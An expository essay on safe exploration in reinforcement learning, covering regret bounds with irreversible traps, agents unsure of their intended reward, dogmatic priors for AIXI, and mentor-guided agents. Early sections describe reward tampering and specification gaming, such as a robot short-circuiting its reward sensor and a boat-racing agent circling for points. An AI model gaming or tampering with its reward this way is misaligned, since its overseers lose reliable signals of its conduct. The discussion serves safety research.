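# Safe exploration and the role of priors in agents that pursue the intended reward under uncertainty

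## Traps, regret and an agent unsure of its intended reward

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown world without getting irrecoverably stuck or causing other serious harm. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems which act, receive rewards and adjust their behaviour to get more of them. Such a system has to try actions to find out what they do. Most of the theory assumes that a bad action loses only a little reward, which the learner can make up later. But many real mistakes can't be made up for, such as a surgical robot killing a patient by cutting the wrong artery.

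Safe exploration is a problem even for an agent that pursues the right goal. The intended reward is the reward function that the designers want maximised. An agent can aim to maximise it and still do irreversible harm, because it is unsure what the intended reward is, or how the world works, and has to act to find out. Such an agent would satisfy the researcher Paul Christiano's condition for intent alignment, which is that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. Which actions the agent tries, and which it never tries, depends heavily on the assumptions it starts with.

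### What the agent believes

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a general setting in which an agent and its world take turns. At each step the agent picks an action, and the world returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The world may have hidden parts, may change over time, and may never return to an earlier state. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that maps any history to an action, or to a probability for each action. Because the history keeps growing, one fixed policy can describe an agent that performs badly at first and well later.

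A hypothesis is one complete guess about how the world responds to actions and which outcomes bring reward. For every history and action, it assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. The prior is the set of weights that the agent gives its hypotheses before it has any evidence. Write w(ν) for the prior weight of hypothesis ν. Averaging all the hypotheses by these weights yields the mixture ξ, the agent's overall forecast. After a history h, the weights become

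w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h) / ξ(h),

which is the posterior. Here ν(h) is the probability that hypothesis ν gave to what the agent in fact saw, given what it did, and ξ(h) is the mixture's probability for the same thing. A hypothesis gains weight when it has predicted better than the average. Two hypotheses that have made identical predictions so far keep the relative weights that the prior gave them, however long the history gets.

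The value of a policy is its expected future reward, usually with later rewards discounted. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises value under the mixture, which means it does as well as possible on average over everything the agent thinks possible. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that this makes it optimal with respect to the agent's beliefs, not the true world. Proofs about such agents therefore nearly always assume realizability, meaning that the prior gives weight to the true hypothesis. The broadest way to secure this is a universal prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, but no computer can carry out the resulting calculation exactly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, say that the prior must contain the true model or something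 close to it, and that computing the posterior must be feasible. A finite list of hypotheses meets both requirements, but they think it is unrealistic for many real settings.

### Intended, written and observed reward

In the setting above, the agent receives the reward as part of what it observes, which leaves out how that reward is produced. Designers want something, write a reward function that they hope captures it, and build a channel that delivers a number to the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, the written reward function (which it calls "implemented") and the observed reward. The written reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer that turns information about the world into a number. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent. Either can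 differ from the intended reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples in which reward goes wrong at different points. In a boat-racing game, an agent that Amodei and Clark trained in 2016 learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored highly and lost every race. The reward channel transmitted the score correctly, but the score was a poor proxy for what the designers meant. In the second, hypothetical example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The written reward function doesn't reward showers, so the signal differs from that function as well as from what the designers meant.

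An agent that pursues the intended reward has to treat both the written reward function and the reward signal as evidence about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function as an observation about what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind. A function written for certain kinds of terrain is rather weak evidence about what the designer would want on a kind they never considered. The paper's agent infers a range of possible true objectives from the written one and plans cautiously where these objectives differ.

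An agent that sees its intended reward can try something and learn whether it was good, but an agent that has to infer its intended reward may try the same thing, see all the consequences, and learn nothing about whether anyone wanted them.

### Staying or leaving

A small example shows how bad either predicament can be. An agent can stay where it is, which earns a reward of 0.5 per step, or leave, which is irreversible. From the step on which it leaves, it earns 1 per step in the good world and 0 in the bad world. Staying gives the agent no information about which world it is in.

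The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret from the start, which is how much less the agent earns, in expectation, than a reference policy would have earned acting in its place from the first step. Here the reference is the best policy for each world. It leaves at once in the good world, earning T over T steps, and stays throughout in the bad world, earning 0.5T.

Now take any policy whatever. As long as the agent stays, its history is the same in both worlds, so it leaves at the same moment in both, or, if it randomises, with the same odds at each moment. Let n be the average number of steps for which it stays, counting T if it never leaves. In the good world it earns T − 0.5n, a regret of 0.5n. In the bad world it earns 0.5n, a regret of 0.5(T − n). The two regrets add up to 0.5T whatever n is, so at least one of them is 0.25T or more. Over a thousand steps, that is a loss of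 at least 250 in one of the worlds. An agent that tosses a coin at the outset and either leaves at once or stays for good has a regret of exactly 0.25T in both, and no cleverness improves on it. (If leaving started to pay only a step later, the figures would shift by a constant.)

Theorists usually call a class of worlds learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in all of them, meaning that regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows. Regret of √T qualifies, because the average loss per step falls from 0.01 after ten thousand steps to 0.001 after a million. Regret of 0.25T does not, because the average stays at 0.25 per step. Therefore no learner achieves sublinear regret in both the good world and the bad one, even though it has only two hypotheses to tell apart and both are simple.

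Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) opens with a starker pair of worlds, in which the agent has two actions, a and b. In one world, a gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, while b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other world, a and b swap roles. If the agent's first move is a with probability q, it loses about (1 − q)T in the first world and qT in the second, so its regret in one of them is at least about T/2. Kosoy's agent has no safe move, whereas the agent that can stay or leave can safely stay in both worlds. Staying can therefore serve as a fallback, meaning an action or policy believed safe, to which an agent turns when it is too uncertain to optimise. But a safe fallback does not ensure low regret. An agent that always stays never does anything irreversible, but it forgoes 0.5T of reward if the world is good.

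A trap is a situation from which an agent can no longer attain the value it could have attained before. Kosoy defines this exactly for finite worlds, using the most that an agent of unlimited patience could earn per step from each state. An action avoids traps if it does not lower this amount. In the bad world, leaving lowers it from 0.5 to 0. In the good world, it is 1 both before and after leaving. Staying there is wasteful but does not lower it either, because the agent can still leave tomorrow.

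### When only the wishes differ

The calculation does not depend on the two worlds working differently. Suppose a household robot can permanently clear out an attic, and the boxes leave the house in the same way in both worlds. In one world the owners wanted the attic empty, so the result is worth 1 a step. In the other they wanted everything kept, so it is worth 0. Continuing the ordinary cleaning is worth 0.5 a step. The robot knows the physics perfectly and is unsure only of the intended reward, yet the bound of 0.25T still applies unchanged. If the robot clears the attic by mistake, it finds out one step after the boxes have gone if it can see the intended reward, and never finds out otherwise.

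Irreversibility is only part of the problem. If the robot can bring the boxes back and observes its intended reward, the problem disappears, because it can clear the attic, see the result, and undo the work if the owners mind, losing about 0.5 in total. But if it doesn't observe its intended reward, being able to undo the work doesn't help. Each step with the attic empty gains 0.5 in one world and loses 0.5 in the other, the robot never gets evidence about which world it is in, and the regrets in the two worlds still add up to 0.5T.

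Everitt and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general theorem in their work on corrupted reward. For any world, we can construct a twin with the same physics and the same observed signal, but with every true reward r replaced by 1 − r. The agent cannot tell the twins apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at each step. Therefore, if any true reward function might lie behind the signal, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The good and bad worlds are twins, since 0.5 becomes 0.5 and 1 becomes 0. The worst policy's worst-case regret in them is 0.5T, which gives the lower bound of 0.25T derived above.

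One may object that the theorem allows too much, since a signal that could mean anything is no evidence of the true reward. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel", which proves the theorem, acknowledges this and therefore specifies how the observed and true rewards are related. It limits how many states can corrupt the signal, makes some states trustworthy, and removes all traps. It shows that even under these assumptions, Bayesian agents that try to correct for the corruption may still suffer nearly maximal regret, so removing traps does not by itself help an agent that cannot observe its intended reward.

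### Regret from the start and regret from the current history

Regret measured from the start includes everything an agent loses as a result of its mistakes. Regret can also be measured from the current history, as how much less the agent will earn from now on than a reference policy that takes over in the situation the agent has already reached.

Suppose the agent leaves on its first step and the world is bad. After a thousand steps, its regret measured from the start is 500. Its regret measured from the current history has been zero since the second step, because every policy earns nothing from there. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) remark drily that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally".

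Asymptotic optimality, a well-known standard of success, requires only that an agent's regret from its current history go to zero in every world of the class. Leike and colleagues, who prove that a particular agent meets the standard, warn against giving the standard much weight because it gives the agent no reason to avoid traps. Worse, an agent that meets it has to explore the traps, since any of them might contain hidden treasure.

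*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) splits regret measured from the start into two parts. Action-based regret compares the agent's actions with the reference policy's actions in the states the agent visits. State-based regret measures how much worse those states are than the ones the reference policy would have reached. For the agent that leaves the bad world at once, action-based regret over a thousand steps is 0.5, all of it from the single bad decision, while state-based regret is 499.5. A criterion that measures only how well the agent acts in its present state can therefore miss nearly the whole loss.

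Regret measured from the current history still has legitimate uses, but a guarantee about it is not itself a safety guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen use it to state their agent's competence and prove the agent's safety by a separate argument.

Even sublinear regret from the start can be too weak when lives are at stake, because it permits any number of serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough for the average regret per step to go to zero. When the loss is the probability of catastrophe, Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore ask that the total over the whole run, not just the average per step, go to zero as the planned length of the run increases.

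### Averaging over the prior

The bound of 0.25T concerns the worse of two worlds. An agent with a prior can ask an easier question, how much it loses on average over the worlds as it weights them. This is Bayesian regret. Let p be the prior weight of the good world. A policy that stays for n steps on average expects to earn

pT + n(0.5 − p),

so the Bayes-optimal policy leaves at once if p is above 0.5 and never leaves if p is below it. Its Bayesian regret is 0.5T times the smaller of p and 1 − p. That is still linear in T unless the agent was certain from the beginning.

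Two agents with p = 0.51 and p = 0.49 have the same goal and have seen the same things, yet one leaves immediately and the other stays forever. In ordinary learning problems the data gradually outweigh the prior, but here the prior determines the one decision that matters. The agent that stays gathers no evidence, because both hypotheses predict exactly what it sees, and the agent that leaves learns which hypothesis is true only when it can no longer use the answer.

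Low Bayesian regret also doesn't rule out a disaster. With p = 0.99 the agent leaves, and its Bayesian regret is only 0.005T. If the world is bad, its regret is 0.5T, a hundred times as much, because the bad world has a prior weight of 0.01. More generally, regret is never negative when the reference is the best policy, so the regret in any one world is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that world's prior weight. Kosoy uses the same conversion for N equally weighted hypotheses, where a bound on Bayesian regret implies a worst-case bound N times larger. The lower a hypothesis's prior weight, the less a Bayesian guarantee protects against it.

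### Three ways round the impossibility

The impossibility holds for an agent that learns only from its own trial and error, so every positive result has to add something to that setting. In their paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues sort the additions into three kinds: assuming that the agent can recover from any error, giving it prior knowledge, or letting it get outside help.

By far the most common way to handle traps is to assume that the agent can recover. Some authors assume an ergodic world, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Others divide time into episodes and return the agent to the start after each one. Leike and colleagues make a more general recoverability assumption. If one agent follows the worst policy for a while and then switches to the best one, and another follows the best policy throughout, the difference in their expected reward from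 the switch onward must shrink to zero as time passes. Under this assumption and some conditions on the discounting, they prove that an agent whose expected regret from the current history vanishes also has sublinear regret from the start. Ruling out traps therefore makes the two measures agree. The assumption fails in the bad world, where the agent that switches can expect 0 per step forever and the other agent 0.5.

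Cohen and colleagues think that habitually assuming ergodicity may have misled the field. An algorithm designed for well-behaved noise often does only slightly worse when the noise is messier, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe. Letting the agent make its fatal mistakes in a simulator, where they are harmless, works only as far as the simulator is faithful. Kosoy has in mind tasks such as surgery, rescue work and controlling a spaceship, in cases where the simulator does not capture all the intricacies of the physical world.

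Prior knowledge addresses the problem more directly. An agent that knows which world it is in has nothing to explore. Kosoy argues that this requirement is weaker than it sounds, because for any task a person can do, someone already has the knowledge. The hard part is getting that knowledge into the algorithm, either by writing a formal specification or by keeping a human in the loop while the agent learns. Plaut and colleagues describe work that assumes an agent knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe, and other work that combines a known safe policy with periodic resets. A known safe policy is not enough by itself for low regret, because the agent choosing between staying and leaving already has one and the bound still holds.

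The remaining option is outside help from a mentor, a trusted human or policy that can choose an action for the agent. A query is a request to a mentor or user for information or for an action, and it usually carries a penalty. If the agent can query a mentor who knows which world it is in, one query on the first step brings its regret to zero in both worlds, apart from that penalty. Querying is especially natural for the robot in front of the attic, because it lacks a fact about the owners' wishes, which the owners can supply without special expertise. Ebtekar and Cohen hold that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety without some external guidance, and Kosoy's pair of worlds supports their claim. The agent that can stay or leave is safe without such guidance only because it began with the knowledge that staying does no harm.

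If a mentor picks the wrong option with probability e, an agent that copies the mentor's answer has a regret of 0.5eT, which is again linear in T. Plaut and colleagues, like Ebtekar and Cohen, measure regret against the mentor rather than the best possible policy, and by that standard the copying agent's regret is zero.

The agent also has to decide when to ask its mentor for help. An agent that asks at every step is as safe as its mentor but saves the mentor no work, so the usual aim is for both the number of queries and the regret to grow more slowly than T. Some agents ask when hypotheses that still carry weight in their posterior disagree about whether an action is safe. Kosoy's agent works this way, delegating to an advisor who then takes the action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent doesn't use a posterior, and asks when its situation is too different from any in which the mentor has already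 shown it what to do.

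## A Bayesian agent with no one to ask

An agent with no mentor and no way to undo its mistakes has only its prior to go by. In the example of staying or leaving, the Bayes-optimal agent leaves at once if it gives the good world more than 0.5, and otherwise stays for good. Now add a terrible world, in which leaving costs the agent 100 at every step from then on. Suppose the prior gives 0.95 to the good world, 0.04 to the bad one and 0.01 to the terrible one. Leaving is then worth

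0.95 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.05

per step, while staying is still worth 0.5. The agent stays, although it is 95% sure that leaving would double its reward. Staying never gives it any evidence, so the decision never changes.

This agent is cautious because it gives the terrible world a weight of 0.01. If the good world keeps its weight of 0.95, the agent stays when the terrible world's weight is above 0.0045 and leaves when it is below. It is hard to see how a designer could justify choosing 0.01 over 0.004.

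An improbable hypothesis can just as easily make an agent reckless. If the agent assigns probability 0.99 to the bad world and 0.01 to a world in which leaving gives a reward of 100 per step, the expected reward from leaving is 1 per step. The agent therefore leaves, although it is 99% sure that it will never receive any reward again. Both agents are maximising the intended reward they expect, and neither has reasoned badly. Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately include very low rewards in their agent's prior to make it cautious.

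### AIXI and the universal prior

A designer who knows little about the world can't pick three hypotheses by hand. The best-known alternative is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It follows the Bayes-optimal policy for a universal prior. In the usual version, a hypothesis ν starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The prior covers every world whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, a slightly larger class than the computable worlds.

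AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It tries an unfamiliar action when its mixture predicts that the information will increase later reward by more than the reward it gives up now. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as solving the trade-off between exploring and exploiting automatically, and says it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. How soon that happens depends on the prior.

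The universal prior also isn't unique, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Formally, the language is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Any such machine can simulate any other using a compiler of fixed length, so switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant.

The choice of universal Turing machine matters little for pure prediction. AIXI extends a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. When that method predicts a computable sequence of bits, it makes at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity in errors, and changing the machine changes this bound only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no similar result is possible for AIXI.

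### The dogmatic prior

Their main construction starts from any computable policy π, however foolish, and any universal mixture ξ. They define a world ν that behaves as follows. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0, and it goes on paying 0 forever. They then form a new mixture,

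ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every hypothesis that had some weight in ξ still has some weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. (The definition lets the weights add up to less than 1.)

Consider an agent that is Bayes-optimal for ξ′ and has followed π so far. Up to now, ν and ξ have made identical predictions, so their relative weights are the same as at the start. After normalising, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε), or about 99% and 1% when ε = 0.01. If the agent deviates from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 per step under ξ, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is just under 0.01. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from following π, following π is its only optimal action.

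Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because it makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy π gets every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. A dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI pulling one arm of a slot machine forever, provided that arm's average payout is above zero.

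Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem because it receives the next bit whatever it predicted, so a false hypothesis about the sequence eventually meets contrary evidence. The agent gets evidence against ν only by deviating from π, which it doesn't do because ν makes the expected loss from deviating too large. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy accurately, but it generally doesn't learn what the policies it never follows would have earned.

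Whether this is dangerous depends on π. If π is to stay, the agent never enters the trap in the bad world. If π is to leave, the agent leaves on the first step because it is 99% sure that staying yields no reward. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that whether AIXI avoids traps depends on its prior.

One commenter in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* proposed a training phase in which an operator overrides the agent's actions. The operator could then make the dogmatic agent deviate from π, which it would never do on its own. If a non-zero reward followed, it would contradict ν, and ν's weight would drop to zero. But a prior can instead place the punishment after the second deviation, or the thousandth, and the thread concedes that with a ridiculous enough prior the training would take ridiculously long. The training also needs an operator who knows which deviations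 are safe, and AIXI has none.

### What is left of optimality

The claim that AIXI is the ideal agent rested on several optimality results, but Leike and Hutter argue that those for the class of all computable worlds mean little. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined a policy's intelligence as the average value it earns over all computable worlds, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI attains the maximum by definition, and *From AGI to ASI* still presents it as the upper bound of this measure, but this holds only if the agent and the measure use the same universal prior. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior whose π is nearly the worst possible policy, and the measure uses a different universal prior, AIXI's intelligence can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Choosing a suitable universal prior for the measure can also bring the score of any computable policy, including doing nothing, arbitrarily close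 to the maximum.

Pareto optimality doesn't involve weights, but every policy satisfies it, including AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Suppose another policy did beat some policy π in this sense. The two must choose different actions after some history. There is a computable world that reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π in that world, which contradicts the assumption.

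A defender of AIXI can reply that a dogmatic prior is contrived and that no one would choose it. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their bad priors are unnatural, and they hope their results will help identify natural ones. But a criterion for naturalness is hard to find. One candidate is that the machine and some standard reference machine can simulate each other with short compilers. But the dogmatic machine for ε = 0.01 can run the reference machine's programs with at most seven additional bits each. Apart from terms that don't depend on π, the compiler for the other direction needs only enough bits to describe π and ε, which is few for a policy like doing nothing. This criterion also requires choosing a reference machine, which raises the same question of which machines are natural.

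They prove that bad universal priors exist, but most reasonable priors could still work well. An older result is harder to avoid because it holds for any prior.

### Stopping too soon

Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI does not eventually act optimally in every computable world, and extended the result to any prior the designer fixes in advance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that theorists had conjectured AIXI would.

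Cohen and colleagues give a small example of the mechanism. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that the second action never starts to give reward, 0.25 to the hypothesis that it does so from the beginning, and progressively smaller probabilities to later starting points. The agent discounts the reward of each further step by a factor of 0.9. On a scale where a steady reward of 1 has the value 1, always taking the safe action has the value 0.5. If the agent tries the other action at the outset and gets nothing, it can return to the safe action, which leaves a value of 0.45. Trying the other action once therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent explores.

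If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action never gives reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent returns to the safe action and never tries again. If the uncertain action starts to give reward at step 200, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on. Its behaviour is still Bayes-optimal, because it assigned that possibility a prior probability of about one in eighty thousand.

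Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a general version of the argument for a prior over all computable worlds. It uses the effective horizon, the number of steps beyond which discounting makes further rewards negligible. In one world, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and an exploratory action sends the agent down a corridor where the reward is 0 for the whole effective horizon. Suppose the agent entered the corridor infinitely often. Because it learns to predict its own rewards, it would eventually have to expect almost nothing on entering. But this world is deterministic and the agent never sees anything that contradicts it, so the world's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. Since the agent could get 0.5 in this world, it must always expect at least 0.5w from acting optimally. These expectations contradict each other, so the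 agent can enter the corridor only finitely often.

A second world is identical up to that point, but from then on the exploratory action gives a reward of 1. The agent has had the same history in both worlds, so it never explores again in the second world either, and it falls short of the best attainable value by 0.5 forever. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The world contains no trap, and exploring would have required at most one walk down the corridor without reward.

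The thesis also shows that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if its prior covers only finite worlds in which every state stays reachable and its effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring the whole world then takes a shrinking fraction of the time the agent cares about. If the horizon stays bounded, as it does with ordinary discounting, a dogmatic prior can still prevent the agent from learning to act optimally in these worlds, because a punishment that outlasts the horizon deters the agent as effectively as a permanent one.

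### Exploring enough for every world

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Strong asymptotic optimality requires that the gap between the best value attainable from the current history and the agent's own value go to zero with probability 1 in every world of the class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the gap's average over time. Three agents are known to meet one of these standards, or something close to it, in all computable worlds.

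- The Thompson sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts optimally for that hypothesis over an effective horizon, and then draws again. The thesis proves that its expected gap goes to zero and leaves open whether it meets the weak standard, though Cohen and colleagues count it as meeting it.
- BayesExp follows the Bayes-optimal policy but explores in a burst whenever it expects to gain more information than a threshold that falls over time. It meets the weak standard if the effective horizon doesn't grow too fast.
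- Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores with a probability that depends on the information it expects to gain. It meets the strong standard if its effective horizon stays bounded.

In 2015 Leike and Hutter listed the strong standard as impossible, based on a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. The thesis points out that the theorem covers only deterministic policies, and Inq avoids it by randomising.

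Such elaborate schemes are necessary because simpler ones miss too much. A common method in reinforcement learning is to take a random action with a small, decreasing probability. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent using this method may never learn about an effect that appears only once every 2^t steps.

Suppose a Thompson sampling agent is in the bad world and has a prior of only 0.01 on the good world. It leaves whenever it draws the good world. Staying provides no evidence, so the chance of drawing the good world remains 1% on every draw. The probability that the agent has left is 63% after a hundred draws and above 99% after five hundred, and it is certain to leave eventually. BayesExp and Inq leave too. Leaving would reveal which world they are in, which amounts to only about 0.08 bits of information, but this amount doesn't shrink while they stay. BayesExp leaves once its falling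 threshold drops below that amount, and Inq leaves because it repeatedly has the same small chance of starting to explore.

The Bayes-optimal agent with that prior would have stayed forever. The three exploring agents end up in the trap, and from then on their gap is zero. In 2015, Leike and Hutter doubted whether the weak standard was worth meeting, because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward.

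### Trying everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues turn this worry into a theorem about every asymptotically optimal agent. Their one assumption about the true world, which they call No Heaven, is that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.

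The first step of the proof shows that the agent tries everything. Take any kind of situation that a program can recognise from the history, such as standing at the top of a staircase, and any computable way of behaving for a fixed number of steps, such as walking straight ahead for five steps. Suppose the situation recurs forever, but the agent tries the behaviour in it only seven times. A different world could match the true one until the eighth attempt and then give a reward of 1 forever. If the true world is computable, so is this one, and an asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in it as well.

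The agent never makes the eighth attempt, so it has the same history in both worlds. In the second world, it could get a value of 1 by making that attempt, but by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't vanish. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts, so the agent must try the behaviour infinitely often.

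To prove the theorem, suppose a recognisable situation keeps recurring, and some behaviour would destroy the agent with probability at least δ each time it tried it there. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries that behaviour infinitely often, and its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − δ)^N. If δ is 0.01, that bound is about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand attempts, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. With probability 1, then, the agent is either destroyed or eventually stops having recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with any fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent in the second case as incapacitated, because anything that can act in the real world normally has some means of destroying itself. For weakly optimal agents, they prove the same result about opportunities that arise with positive frequency.

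The theorem holds for any event, and destruction is only one example. An asymptotically optimal household robot would therefore also burn the house down, unless doing so had become impossible for it. This is true even if the robot observes its intended reward and fire yields none, because the robot has to rule out the possibility that the next fire would yield a reward of 1 forever.

Hardly anyone would take that possibility seriously, and the theorem depends on demanding a guarantee in every computable world, including those where the laws of nature will suddenly change. A Bayesian agent also considers such worlds, but it gives them small weights and compares these with what it stands to lose. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never find out. An asymptotically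 optimal agent would have to jump, unless we excluded the strange worlds from its class. But then we would have to know beforehand what cannot happen, and the guarantee would no longer cover an agent that needs to learn this for itself.

The theorem also doesn't predict that a particular exploring agent will run a fatal experiment within its working life. It concerns behavior in the limit of infinite time, and an agent could in principle serve its owners for centuries first. But the theorem does mean that asymptotic optimality can't be the goal of safe exploration, because any agent that attains it in a sufficiently dangerous world eventually runs such an experiment.

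Bayes-optimality and asymptotic optimality thus fail differently. A Bayes-optimal agent does as well as possible on average over its prior, but it may not learn to act well in the true world or avoid traps there. Nearly any behaviour is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. An asymptotically optimal agent learns to act well in the true world whatever its prior, but only from the situation its own experiments have left it in. In light of their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. That decision is reasonable if the prior is, but neither standard tests whether the prior is reasonable.

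### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Their own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. At each step it either takes the action that is Bayes-optimal for its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. The mentor need not be an expert, but the designers must trust the mentor not to cause the disasters they are worried about.

Mentee has a prior over worlds and a separate prior over the policies that the mentor might be following. Both contain the truth, and both have finite entropy, which means that Mentee has only a finite amount left to learn. It defers to the mentor with the probability

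β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × G(m, k)},

where the sum runs over every burst length m and, for each m, over the values of k from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain by letting the mentor act for m steps, and η is a constant that sets how readily it defers. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1 over all m and k, so β is a proper probability. Including the recent past (k > 0) keeps the chance of deferring up throughout a burst, so that Mentee has a real chance of following the mentor for all m steps.

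Cohen and colleagues prove two results, assuming the effective horizon stays bounded. The first is that β goes to zero, so Mentee needs its mentor less and less. If β exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often, Mentee would gain infinite information, but it has only a finite amount to gain. The second is that Mentee's value eventually at least matches what the mentor would achieve from the same history. Once Mentee has learned all it can from the mentor's actions, it accurately predicts what it would earn by following the mentor and by following its own policy. It picks the policy it predicts to be better, so it can't keep falling behind the mentor.

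The experiments ran Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid, using software built on *AIXIjs* (2017), a demo for agents of this type. Some cells, always at least five moves from the start, contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell was a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than the mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of the steps.

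The experiment was small, and all the learners used an approximate planner that looked only six steps ahead. The comparison also didn't include an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent, which might have avoided the traps too by exploring little. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of having a mentor from the benefit of not being driven to explore.

Cohen and colleagues state that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises reward under its posterior, and if it generalises badly from what it has seen, it may end up in a disaster that the mentor would have avoided. Their second result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only regret from the current history.

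They also considered letting a mentor block dangerous actions, and would prefer this wherever the mentor can recognise the danger in time. They worry that a mentor may avoid a complicated and disastrous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins to carry it out. Mentee requires less of the mentor, who only has to act as usual.

Yet Mentee makes little use of the evidence in its mentor's behaviour. Its beliefs about the world are independent of its beliefs about the mentor's policy, and it updates its beliefs about the world only on observations and rewards. Suppose its mentor is one of the owners of the house with the full attic, and the intended reward never appears in what Mentee observes. Mentee can watch the owner walk past the attic day after day and learn to predict very accurately that the owner will leave the boxes alone,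 without becoming any less confident that the owner wants them gone.

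## An agent that defers because it is unsure of the reward

An agent can learn from an owner who keeps walking past the boxes in the attic only if it has hypotheses that connect what people do with what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this connection by working backwards from a person's behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with having a robot simply watch and infer. First, if the robot adopts the reward it infers, then after watching someone make coffee every morning it will seek coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if no robot were there, never shows the robot where the spare supplies are or what to do about a pot on a hot plate.

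They propose a game instead, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the human's reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants and is known only to the human. The robot starts with a prior over θ and doesn't observe the reward. The human knows the robot's prior. A full specification lists the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of each next state given both actions, the possible values of θ, the reward function, the prior and the discount factor. The robot tries to maximise the human's reward throughout, and gets better at this as it learns about θ.

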